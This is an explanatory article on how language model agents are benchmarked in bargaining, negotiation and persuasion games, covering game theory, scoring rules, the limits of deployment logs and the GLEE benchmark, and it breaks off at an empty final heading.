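# Benchmarking language model agents in strategic games, negotiation and persuasion

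## What is being tested when language models bargain, negotiate or persuade?

A language model agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it take actions, such as making an offer, accepting one or sending a message to another party. Since about 2023, researchers have had these agents bargain with each other and with people, mostly in simulated games with stakes the researchers choose. A benchmark is a fixed set of such games and a rule for scoring play. Bargaining in the narrow sense means dividing something that both sides want. Negotiation usually adds free conversation and several issues at once, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In persuasion, one party tries to change what another believes or does using only words.

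The scaffold is the program around the model, made up of the prompts, control logic and fallback rules that turn a model into an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the harness and defines the agent as the model plus the harness. A benchmark score therefore measures the two together. If a model answers "I could live with 45" and the scaffold accepts only a bare number, a fallback rule may record a refusal, and the agent loses money for a reason that has little to do with bargaining.

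### A game with $100

In the ultimatum game, two agents must divide $100. The proposer offers the responder an amount, which the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

The two agents are the players, and their actions are naming an amount, accepting and refusing. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player. The usual simplification is to equate it with the dollars received, but this can be wrong because a responder who resents an offer of $10 may prefer getting nothing to accepting it.

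An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by departing alone. We can find one here by working backward from the last move. A responder who cares only about dollars accepts $1 because it is more than zero, so a proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $99. Working backward also rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. Suppose the responder vows to refuse anything below $50 and the proposer therefore offers $50. This is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by changing strategy alone, but the threat is empty because a responder who cares only about dollars would accept $20 if offered it. Game theorists call the stricter solution, which requires sensible play at every point in the game, a subgame perfect equilibrium.

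People do not play the equilibrium of the ultimatum game. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% on average and responders refuse 16% of offers. Responders refuse low offers most often. In the classroom data from *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), fewer than a fifth of people would accept $1. The equilibrium offer is therefore a poor choice against such responders. If p(x) is the chance that a responder accepts an offer of x dollars, the proposer earns (100 − x) × p(x) on average. The acceptance rates below are invented, but they follow the general human pattern.

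| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average lost to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $99 | $19.80 | $0.20 | $80 |
| $20 | 50% | $80 | $40 | $10 | $50 |
| $40 | 90% | $60 | $54 | $36 | $10 |
| $50 | 98% | $50 | $49 | $49 | $2 |

A wholly selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer $40, the best of the four. What looks like kindness can be good arithmetic.

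The responder might first be allowed to send a message, such as "I refuse anything under $40." This is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing and binds no one. It should not affect the outcome if both players care only about money and know this about each other. Private information, meaning facts that only one player knows, complicates matters. For example, some responders might have a $30 offer elsewhere that they can take if they refuse, and the proposer cannot tell which ones. These responders have a reservation value of $30, the point below which a deal leaves them worse off, and would like to say so. But responders without an outside offer gain just as much from making the same claim, so a careful proposer learns nothing from it. In practice, talk often changes offers anyway, and this is much of what makes testing language models interesting.

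### What one transcript leaves open

If a proposer offers $50 and the responder accepts, that single record leaves the reason for the offer unclear. The proposer may like equal shares, it may have worked out that people refuse low offers, or it may have repeated the most common answer in its training text without considering the responder. An accepted offer of $20 could equally reflect a shrewd reading of the opponent or luck, since half the responders in the table accept $20.

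Mei and colleagues ran into this ambiguity when they asked GPT-4, an early model, to play each role 30 times. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it offered exactly half every time. The researchers then estimated which mixture of its own and its partner's payoff would best explain its choices, and in this game the best fit was pure selfishness, since half is a profitable offer to make to people. As responder, it most often said it would accept $1, with a second cluster of answers at $50. It took a second game to show that selfishness did not explain all of its behavior, because GPT-4 also gave away half in the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse and a selfish player gives nothing.

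Comparing the same game with and without refusal is therefore a natural test. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran this comparison on ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, with 150 queries for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. Only five models offered more when the other side could refuse. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing when refusal was impossible. When refusal was possible, its most frequent offer was still one rupee, though it often offered more, and in its written reasoning it weighed how little it could offer without being refused.

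Polachek and colleagues interpret the other five models' behavior as a failure to grasp the strategic difference between the games. That is plausible for a model that gives more when refusal is impossible. It would be less fair to an agent that gives half in both games, since that agent may understand the threat of refusal but prefer equal shares. To separate these cases, the experimenter needs to add a condition that tells the agent to earn as much as it can.

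The wording of the instructions also affects offers. The instructions in this study, taken from a 2011 experiment in India, explain why a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. People in that experiment offered 19% on average, about half the usual share, though the unusually high stakes may have contributed. With nearly the same wording, the models' average offers ranged from 2% to 45%.

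### Capability, disposition and outcome

A benchmark may be presented as measuring what an agent can do, how it tends to treat others, or how each side fares. Papers often report measurements of one of these but discuss another.

The first thing a test can measure is capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". In the $100 game, one lucky acceptance would not show that the agent succeeds reliably, and the agent counts as trying only if it is pursuing the goal on which the experimenter scores it. A capability test would therefore tell the proposer to maximise its own dollars, run it many times against responders with known acceptance rates, and compare its average payoff with the best available, which is $54 among the offers in the table.

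A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, for instance to share equally, to bluff or to give in. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls this a propensity and models it mathematically. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the agent's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so more ability always means a higher chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when θ, which now stands for the agent's propensity, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Generosity in the $100 game follows this pattern, because the other player refuses offers that are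 too small, and the agent gives away more than it needs to if its offers are too large.

The same framework explains how a capable agent can fail. A skilled communicator with little tendency to manipulate may do badly on a persuasion task, so a low score would not show that it lacked the skill. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the idea by prompting models towards one extreme or the other of a propensity, then giving them questions easy enough that ability was not the limiting factor. Propensity and capability together predicted performance better than either did alone. The four propensities they tested included risk aversion and introversion but not generosity or toughness, so the result is at most suggestive for bargaining.

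Outcome covers what both sides end up with, including when a deal fails. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. No score is wrong, but "the better negotiator" means something different under each. An early negotiation benchmark from EPFL dlab, a Swiss university laboratory, reported both an average over all games, with failed negotiations counted as zero, and an average over completed games only. In the table, the $1 offer scores best over completed games, at $99, but the $40 offer scores best over all games. The $50 offer gives the highest total for both sides because it wastes the least money.

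Imitating people is another goal. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores how well models predict human choices separately from how well they play to win. A model that imitated proposers well would spread its offers as people do, including some bad ones, whereas a model that earned well would settle on offering $40. Current models imitate people poorly in one respect, the variety of their choices. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 78,657 people across ten game roles. People's choices varied widely, but the model mostly gave the same one or two answers when its prompt had no personality description.

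That bunching also affects scores, because the acceptance column in the table depends entirely on who responds. If every responder is a copy of a model that always accepts $1, the equilibrium offer becomes the best one. Researchers distinguish self-play, in which copies of one agent meet, from cross-play, in which different agents meet. When two copies divide a fixed sum, their average share of any completed deal is always half, so EPFL dlab looked at how often such games ended in agreement. Cross-play can show which agents gain at others' expense, but only relative to the opponents tested. Huang and colleagues note that most tests of strategic play still pit models against other models.

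### Why experimenters match their games

A matched dataset is a set of games that share rules, payoffs and prompts and differ in one chosen factor, such as the model. Experimenters want one because most comparisons are meant to show how a different agent would have done in the same situation. If agent A bargained over $100 with patient opponents and agent B over $10,000 with impatient ones, the difference in their earnings could be due to the stakes or the opponents rather than the agents.

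In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, divide 100 units with a recipient who could not refuse. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in one word, which described the decision-maker as either generous or selfish. The model gave an average of 49.1% with the generous word and 22.1% with the selfish one. Because the prompts were otherwise identical, the word accounts for the 27-point difference. The model gave 46.4% with a neutral prompt, so nearly all of the difference came from describing the decision-maker as selfish.

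Results still vary by chance under matched conditions, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce different offers, so each condition needs many runs. An experimenter needs nearly 400 games per condition to distinguish a true acceptance rate of 50% from one of 60%, with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using an identical prompt can also favor some models over others. EPFL dlab acknowledged that a different set of prompts would probably have suited each model better. In a game of several rounds, only the start is matched, because two agents that open with different offers then face different replies.

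### From human dialogues to purchasing agents

The first widely used data came from people. In 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a collection of 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of online workers divided books, hats and balls. Each worker had private point values for the items, so the researchers could compute what every division was worth to each side. They trained a model on the dialogues, then improved it by having it negotiate with a copy of a model trained on the same dialogues. *CraigslistBargain*, which He He and colleagues released in 2018, contains 6,682 dialogues in which a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of goods from real advertisements. The buyer had a private target price but may still have gained from a deal above it, so the target gives less information about payoffs than the point values in *Deal or No Deal?* do.

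Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Promises are not binding, so the negotiation is what game theorists call cheap talk. Across 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average. It was a specialised system in which a planning component chose the moves and a language model wrote messages to suit them.

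General-purpose chat models made such custom training unnecessary. In 2023 Yao Fu and colleagues had two models haggle over the price of a balloon while a third coached one of them, and Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues built negotiations among six parties with secret scores. In January 2024 Tim Davidson and colleagues introduced the EPFL dlab benchmark, in which models negotiate a rental agreement that can be made harder by adding issues. In their self-play tests, Claude 2 reached agreement most often and Llama 2 could not complete the task. Larger suites followed later in 2024, including GTBench and GLEE (Games in Language-based Economic Environments), which covers bargaining, negotiation and persuasion.

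By July 2026, companies were using AI agents in real negotiations. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report from PYMNTS, describes agents at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone that negotiate binding contracts with suppliers in volumes no human team could handle. These contracts show what the parties agreed to, but seldom the worst terms either side would have accepted.

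## Why not simply study the logs of deployed agents?

Companies that let agents negotiate for them already have logs of what those agents did, and these logs have advantages over simulated games. An agent that concedes too much loses its owner real money. The supplier on the other side has real costs, deadlines and other customers, and the goods and circumstances vary more than they would in scenarios written by researchers. The stakes can also be large. Procurement Magazine (2025) reports that the biggest single deal negotiated by agents from Pactum, a company that sells negotiation software, was worth $140.5 million.

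In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study how well one can predict an unfamiliar agent's next move. They call marketplace logs the most direct testbed for this question, but they use simulated games because such logs are rarely public and typically do not allow a systematic comparison of many agents under matched conditions with known payoffs. Companies could solve the first problem by publishing more logs. The second is harder, because a company's own analysts will often lack those comparisons and payoffs too.

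### What the public can see

Supplier negotiation is the clearest case of agents bargaining over money, but outsiders see mostly averages. Pactum reports that Honeywell, an industrial manufacturer, has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations with Pactum's software and improved its payment terms by 10%. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply-chain trade association ASCM, reports that a chatbot reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers and saved Walmart 3% on average. The 68% excludes suppliers that ignored the invitation, and the 3% depends on what one assumes Walmart would otherwise have paid. Some deals also depend on a human. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the logistics research center MIT CTL, notes that a human expert approves the final agreements at Maersk, whereas Walmart's system settles terms for some low-margin goods without approval.

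Records of shopping agents are larger but less detailed. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Shopping made up 10% of the requests on which the agent took action. To protect privacy, the researchers had a classifier label a reworded description of what each user wanted, and they published only aggregates. These show that people asked the agent to find or buy products, but not what it paid or which products it didn't choose. Haggling between consumers' agents still seemed to be in the future in October 2026, when *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) described an agent that might soon discuss the price of a second-hand bicycle with the seller's agent.

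Payment records are another source of data on deployed agents. x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for data or computing over the web, with each payment visible on a public blockchain. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments on one network, Base, in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. In 21% of payments, the payer and payee were the same wallet or the money circulated in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Trade between independent parties was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million, a wide range because the blockchain does not identify who controls a wallet. Even payments between independent parties are usually simple transfers at a fixed price, with no offers or refusals before them.

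AI laboratories see far more than they publish. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through other software. Nearly half concerned software engineering, and e-commerce made up no more than a few percent. Anthropic could not link one agent's calls into a session or tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, relies on automated classifiers so that researchers do not read the messages themselves. Other studies have had to rely on indirect evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of about 177,000 tools that agents can use, and *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews, with similar cases merged partly for confidentiality.

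Complete traces do exist for programming. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, including failed ones. Each session normally includes the prompt, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. *SWE-chat* (2026), a similar collection with more than 229,000 user prompts, covers only developers who chose to install a logging tool, which Richards and colleagues think biases it towards success. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found that many public datasets concern failures in carrying out a task, and that records of longer and more general work come particularly from software engineering. Coding agents usually have no counterpart with opposing goals, so we can learn little about bargaining from these traces.

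Agents are hard to compare from logs, even public ones. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the workflow runs in AgentLogs, and 25.3% of sessions lack a record of which model ran. Developers also chose which tasks to hand over and which agent to give them to.

### The outcome that never happened

Suppose a company wants to know whether agent B would negotiate lower prices with suppliers than agent A. Let Yᵢ(A) and Yᵢ(B) be the prices that A and B would pay in negotiation i, which statisticians call potential outcomes. The effect of using B instead of A is Yᵢ(B) − Yᵢ(A). But only one agent takes part in each negotiation, so the company observes only one of the two prices. The other price is the counterfactual, and more detailed logging does not reveal it because the other agent did not take part in that negotiation.

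What a log does supply is the average price that each agent paid in the negotiations it handled. The gap between these averages has two components:

B's average − A's average = effect of the agent + difference in the cases

The effect of the agent is the average of Y(B) − Y(A) over the negotiations that B handled. The difference in the cases is the average A would have paid in B's negotiations minus the average it paid in its own. In the following invented example, both agents buy the same part from suppliers who are either easy or hard to bargain with.

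| Agent | Easy suppliers | Hard suppliers | Average in the log | Average on an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, at $80 each | 20, at $100 each | $84 | $90 |
| B | 20, at $78 each | 80, at $98 each | $94 | $88 |

B looks $10 worse in the log, yet it pays $2 less than A with each kind of supplier. A would have averaged $96 with B's suppliers, so B's harder mix of suppliers adds $12 to the gap and its better bargaining subtracts $2. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

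If the log records which suppliers are hard, an analyst can correct for the difference by comparing the agents within each kind of supplier and then averaging over the same mix, as in the last column. This correction assumes that the hard suppliers who went to B were no tougher than those who went to A. It also requires both agents to have dealt with both kinds, which may not happen in real deployments. Pactum's *Capture savings* advertises agents for the hundreds of small suppliers that no human buyer has time to negotiate with. A customer that used the agents this way would have few human negotiations with small suppliers to compare with the agents' negotiations.

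The notation also rests on an unstated assumption that the price in one negotiation depends only on the agent that handles it. MIT CTL describes Maersk's system as getting better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. If a new agent took over in the tenth round, it would inherit the relationship its predecessor had built, but the log would record the result under the new agent.

Some logs contain nearly identical requests made to different systems, which can be compared. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) paired sessions that opened with almost the same request, one to Perplexity's search product and one to its agent, and treated each pair as one task attempted twice. They estimate that the agent cut completion time from 269 minutes to 36. Three of the four authors work for Perplexity (PPC Land, *Perplexity co-authored the study that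 praises its own AI agents*). The design still seems sensible, although someone who turns to the agent may have a bigger job in mind than the opening request reveals. It would be harder to use for bargaining, because two negotiations can open with the same request but involve suppliers with quite different costs. The study also measured time, cost and user dissatisfaction, but not what anyone gained from a deal.

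A better solution is to control which agent gets which case, ideally by assigning them at random. *AI and Procurement* reports a field experiment with a trading company that compared the wholesale prices suppliers quoted to female, male and chatbot buyers. Simulations can also be restarted from the same moment. *BazaarBench* (2026) ran simulated marketplaces of language model agents for 30 days each, saved their state, and restarted them for seven more days, in many cases with a different model behind 20 of the agents. This produced 45 continuations from three original markets. Small live markets such as Project Deal, which the organisers ran several times, fall somewhere between such simulations and an ordinary log.

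### A price is not a gain

Even if the company establishes that B pays less, it cannot tell from prices alone whether the deals were worth making. A buyer's payoff is v − p, where p is the price and v is the buyer's reservation value, the most it could pay without losing by the deal. If the part is worth $95 to the company, a purchase at $80 gains $15 and a purchase at $100 loses $5. In that case, A lost $5 on every deal with a hard supplier, and B lost $3. A benchmark that scored agents by the share of negotiations ending in a deal would count all of these deals as successes.

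Agent C pays easy suppliers $80 and walks away from hard ones. In the next table, each agent faces an equal mix of easy and hard suppliers, and a failed negotiation counts as a gain of zero.

| Agent | Deals closed | Average price paid | Average gain if the part is worth $95 | Average gain if it is worth $105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | $90 | $5 | $15 |
| B | 100% | $88 | $7 | $17 |
| C | 50% | $80 | $7.50 | $12.50 |

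C is the best agent if the part is worth $95 and the worst if it is worth $105. The log would be identical in both cases, so the company could not work out which agent to use from any analysis of prices and deal rates. It would need a payoff label, which is a record of what each outcome was worth to each party. In a simulated game, the experimenter has this from the start because they assigned the values.

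A company may know its own side of a negotiation. ASCM reports that Walmart's chatbot works within precise limits on what it may concede, and a private log could store them. These limits are not quite reservation values, because a cautious manager might set a limit well short of the price at which the company would rather not buy. Contracts with several terms are also harder to value. In its pilot, Walmart saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms to 35 days on average, and adding these gains together requires knowing how much a day's delay in payment is worth in dollars.

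The supplier's reservation value is even harder to obtain, and without it nobody can calculate the surplus, which is the buyer's value minus the supplier's. Suppose again that the part is worth $95 and the agent pays $80. If the supplier would have accepted $78, the agent has won $15 of a possible $17, which is excellent bargaining, but if the supplier would have accepted $40, the agent has won only $15 of a possible $55.

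### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation is an attempt to estimate how one agent would do from records of another agent's behavior, without running the new agent on live cases. The simplest version is inverse propensity weighting. It gives a recorded case more weight if the new agent would have been more likely than the old one to act in that way. Say the log holds n cases, and in case i the old agent saw situation xᵢ, took action aᵢ and earned rᵢ. The estimate of the new agent's average earnings is

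V = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where π(a | x) is the probability that an agent takes action a in situation x.

We can try this on the $100 ultimatum game from the previous section, in which an offer of $20 earned the proposer $40 on average and an offer of $40 earned $54. Suppose the old agent offered $20 in 80% of games and $40 in the other 20%, earning $42.80 on average, and the new agent would reverse these proportions. Each recorded offer of $20 then gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and each offer of $40 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or four. Over 100 games the weighted total is 80 × ¼ × $40 + 20 × 4 × $54 = $5,120, or $51.20 per game, which is what the new agent would earn on average.

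For a single decision such as an opening price, a company that randomises a little and records the probabilities could do this well. Most agent logs are harder to use this way. The analyst needs the probability of each action the old agent took, and the fields that Richards and colleagues list for AgentLogs, for example, include prompts, reasoning and token usage but no action probabilities. The analyst could sometimes estimate them by running the old agent many times on the same input, if its model is still available and the log captured everything the agent saw. Free text makes this harder, because an agent rarely writes the same message twice. Grouping messages by the price they name avoids this problem but ignores any effect of the wording.

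The method also needs overlap, meaning that the old agent had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. If the old agent never offered $50, the log has no $50 offers to reweight. Scaffolds probably make such gaps common, since a fixed rule such as "never pay more than $90" gives every higher price a probability of zero. Overlap also fails if the old agent always does the same thing in a given situation and the new one does something else.

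In a negotiation of several turns, the weight is the product of the ratios at every turn:

w = Π π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen before turn t. The other party's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel and the analyst doesn't need to know them. This assumes that the other party responds to the same history in the same way whichever agent it faces.

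Weighting games by this product soon leaves very little data. Suppose the old agent chose between two moves by tossing a coin at each of ten turns, and the new agent would always make one particular choice. Their choices would match throughout a game with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or in about one game in 1,024. Each matching game gets a weight of 1,024 and every other game gets zero, so a log of 100,000 games would leave about 98 usable games. Telling a 50% acceptance rate from a 60% one takes nearly 400 games per condition, which would require around 400,000 logged games for the new agent alone.

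Statisticians can reduce the noise, often by adding a model that predicts what would have followed the moves the old agent did not make. This can help a great deal if the model is accurate. But a model of how a supplier would have replied to a different offer is a simulation of the supplier, so the analyst again relies on simulated behavior, now without known payoffs.

### What economists recover without payoff labels

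An economist might reply that records of human bargaining have been informative despite having the same gaps. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) examined eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets buyers and sellers exchange offers instead of trading at the listed price. The public version of the records, NBER's *eBay Best Offer Bargaining Data*, covers 98 million listings from May 2012 to June 2013. It includes the offers, counteroffers and their timing, but its description lists no private values.

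Buyers and sellers bargained over more than 25 million of the listings. A third of these interactions ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts when each side knows the other's value. Most of the rest ended in delay or disagreement, which theories of private information can explain. In a 2017 draft, Backus and colleagues also reported that the stronger party typically did better and that people made offers that split the difference. Such findings about behavior need few assumptions, but they do not establish how much anyone gained.

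Estimating gains requires stronger assumptions and a setting with unusually suitable records. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) uses records of about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars to dealers at six American auction houses. The seller sets a secret minimum price and dealers bid. If the highest bid is below the minimum, the bidder and the seller can bargain by phone, with that bid as the first offer. The records contain the offers made in these negotiations, including those that failed.

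Larsen estimates the buyers' values from the auction. As the price rises, a dealer should drop out when it reaches what the car is worth to them, so the final price is about the second-highest value among the bidders. Let F(p) be the share of dealers who value the car at p or less. With N bidders, the chance that the auction ends at p or less is N × F(p)ᴺ⁻¹ − (N − 1) × F(p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to the observed share of auctions that end at p or less lets one solve for F(p). For example, if there are two bidders and half of the auctions end at $6,000 or less, then 29% of dealers value such a car at $6,000 or less.

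Larsen infers how much sellers value their cars from how they respond to the first offer. A seller who accepts $6,000 presumably values the car at no more than that, and one who breaks off the talks presumably values it at no less. A counteroffer is consistent with either. If 50% of sellers accepted, 30% made a counteroffer and 20% walked away, then between 50% and 80% would value the car at $6,000 or less. This gives a range for the whole population of sellers rather than a value for each one. Larsen could still estimate that in over half of the failed negotiations the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, and that bargaining lost between 12% and 23% of the available gains from trade.

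Larsen and Zhang (2021) use a seller's secret minimum price to infer how much the seller values the car. A higher minimum may bring a better price but makes a sale less likely. Suppose lowering the minimum slightly would raise the chance of a sale by one percentage point and the expected revenue by $60. If the seller sees no benefit in changing the minimum in either direction, they must value the car at about $60/0.01, or $6,000. Larsen and Zhang find that buyers and sellers had similar bargaining power on average, although manufacturers selling cars had much more.

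Larsen's estimates assume that both sides care only about their average gain, that the number of bidders is unrelated to how much they value the car, and that their private values are independent after accounting for what everyone in the market knows about the car. Larsen defends the assumption of private values partly by noting that some dealers already have a customer in mind. The estimates also assume that nobody accepts a price that leaves them worse off than walking away, which seems reasonable for professional car dealers.

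It is a poor assumption that language model agents reject bad deals, because whether they do is one of the things a benchmark is supposed to test. In the supplier example, A paid $100 for a part worth $95. An economist who inferred that the part was worth at least $100 would have recorded A's mistake as a gain. The inference is safer if a person sets a limit and the scaffold blocks any deal beyond it, because any accepted price must then be within that limit.

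The economists Larsen, Lu and Zhang also came fairly close to ranking agents from logs in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, a study of human mediators. They used records that identify which employee mediated each used-car negotiation. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. They did this by helping the parties agree faster rather than by pushing them to persist. A company could make the same comparison between versions of its agent if it assigned versions to negotiations at random and recorded which version handled each one. But in the supplier example, ranking by deals closed would still favor A and B over C even if the part were worth only $95.

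## How is an economic game turned into a benchmark?

A simulated game provides the payoff labels that company logs lack, but its designer has to turn an economic model into instructions that a language model can follow, extract moves from the language model's replies and choose formulas for scoring the result. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) does this for three well-known economic models, using two-player games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion with players called Alice and Bob. It uses "negotiation" to mean only agreeing on the price of a product.

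### From a bargaining model to a score

In the bargaining game, Alice and Bob must divide a sum M. Alice proposes a division in round 1. If Bob refuses, he makes a proposal in round 2, and they alternate until somebody accepts. If the rounds run out first, both get nothing. Delay is costly, because each player has a discount factor δ, the fraction of its value that money keeps from one round to the next. If they agree in round t that Alice gets a share p, the payoffs are

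Alice: M × p × δ_Aᵗ⁻¹

Bob: M × (1 − p) × δ_Bᵗ⁻¹

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10,000, and Alice's discount factor is 0.9 while Bob's is 0.8. If they agree in round 3 that Alice gets 60%, there have been two rounds of delay, so her $6,000 is worth 0.9² × $6,000 = $4,860 to her, and Bob's $4,000 is worth 0.8² × $4,000 = $2,560 to him.

The agents never see these equations. GLEE's instructions present discounting as inflation, telling a player that "with each passing round, the money is worth 10% less for you". They also state how much money there is and, if the deadline is known, how many rounds remain before both players get nothing. The sample bargaining instructions do not tell the agent to earn as much as it can, so an offer of half is as ambiguous here as in the ultimatum game. The negotiation instructions are clearer, at least in the version for human sellers, which gives the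 goal as earning as much money as possible.

The proposer replies in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with one field for each player's amount and one for a message. The responder replies with a decision to accept or reject. Only the amounts and the decision affect the payoffs, so the program never has to interpret an offer written in prose, and a message that promises half does not change a demand for 90%. In Shapira and colleagues' sample game, Alice asks for $900 of $1,000 with a message that begins "Let's start fair." Bob refuses and proposes equal shares, which Alice accepts. Bob's money loses 10% of its value each round and Alice's loses none, so Bob earns $450 and Alice earns $500.

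Two facts about the outcome are enough to score a finished bargaining game: the round of agreement and Alice's share. Together with the game's configuration, meaning its particular setting of the parameters, they give each player's payoff, which GLEE calls self-gain. GLEE also scores the pair:

Efficiency = δ_Aᵗ⁻¹ × p + δ_Bᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − p)

Fairness = 1 − 4 × (p − ½)²

The 60/40 split in round 3 has an efficiency of 0.486 + 0.256 = 0.742, so delay destroyed about a quarter of the money's value. Fairness is 1 for equal shares and 0 when one player takes everything. For this split it is 1 − 4 × 0.1² = 0.96.

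The fairness formula uses the agreed shares without adjusting for the value they have lost by the time of the agreement. If Alice's money keeps its value and Bob's loses 20% a round, an equal split of $10,000 in round 11 is worth $5,000 to Alice and $537 to Bob, yet its fairness is the maximum of 1. Efficiency depends on who gets the money as well as on the delay. If the 60/40 split in round 3 had favored Bob, efficiency would have been 0.708 instead of 0.742, because more of the money would have gone to the player for whom it loses value faster.

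A failed game gets an efficiency of 0 but a fairness of 1, because both players receive the same amount. This is defensible for a single game, but it distorts averages. Suppose one pair of agents always agrees on a 70/30 split, which gives an average fairness of 0.84. Another pair agrees on 75/25 half the time and otherwise fails to agree. Its average fairness is higher, at 0.875, although its deals are more lopsided and half its games leave both players with nothing. Here the scoring rule itself creates a trade-off between fairness and efficiency, although Shapira and colleagues say the scoring of failed games highlights a natural one.

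*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reuses GLEE's data but gives failed bargaining a fairness of 0. Under this rule, the second pair would average 0.375. Anyone comparing fairness figures from the two papers needs to know which rule produced them.

### What theory predicts for the same game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the version of this game without a last round in 1982. Let x be the share Alice keeps when she proposes, and y the share Bob keeps when he proposes. Bob can refuse and get y one round later, which is worth δ_B × y to him now, so Alice must offer him that much and x = 1 − δ_B × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ_A × x. Solving the two equations gives

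x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B)

With discount factors of 0.9 for Alice and 0.8 for Bob, Alice's share is 0.2/0.28, or 0.714. In equilibrium she proposes this split in round 1 and Bob accepts, so they earn $7,143 and $2,857. Both earn more than they would from the 60/40 split in round 3, although the fairness score is lower, at 0.82. Alice gets more than Bob partly because she is more patient and partly because she moves first.

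A known deadline changes the prediction. GLEE's finite bargaining games last up to 12 rounds, so Bob makes the last offer and could then keep everything. In round 11 Alice must offer him 80% and can keep only 20%. In round 10 Bob must offer her 90% of that 20%, which is 18%. Repeating this reasoning back to round 1 gives Alice 61%, compared with 71% without a deadline. The difference is greater when the players are more patient. If both have a discount factor of 0.95, the deadline reduces Alice's equilibrium share from 51% to 24%.

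Shapira and colleagues define the discount factors as less than 1, but they also use a value of 1, at which a player loses nothing by waiting. If both factors are 1, Rubinstein's formula becomes 0/0, and any division can be an equilibrium of the game without a deadline. For example, if Alice always insists on 60% and Bob on 40%, neither gains by demanding more, because the other would refuse and they would later agree on the same split, with no loss in value. If only one player's factor is 1, the formula gives that player everything. GLEE uses four discount factors for each player, making 16 pairs, and 7 of these have either no unique prediction or an all-or-nothing one. For those pairs, distance from equilibrium would be a poor measure of skill, especially as real opponents tend to refuse very small offers.

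GLEE's "infinite" games have a last round that the players are not told about. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aglan, 2026) reports that in the public data these games end at round 99, whereas *Sequential LLM Release* describes the ending as random. Alice makes the offers in odd-numbered rounds, so she would make the last one. The cutoff hardly matters if money loses 10% of its value each round, because almost nothing would be left by then. But if money keeps its value, an agent whose designer had studied the data could exploit the cutoff.

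### Negotiating a price

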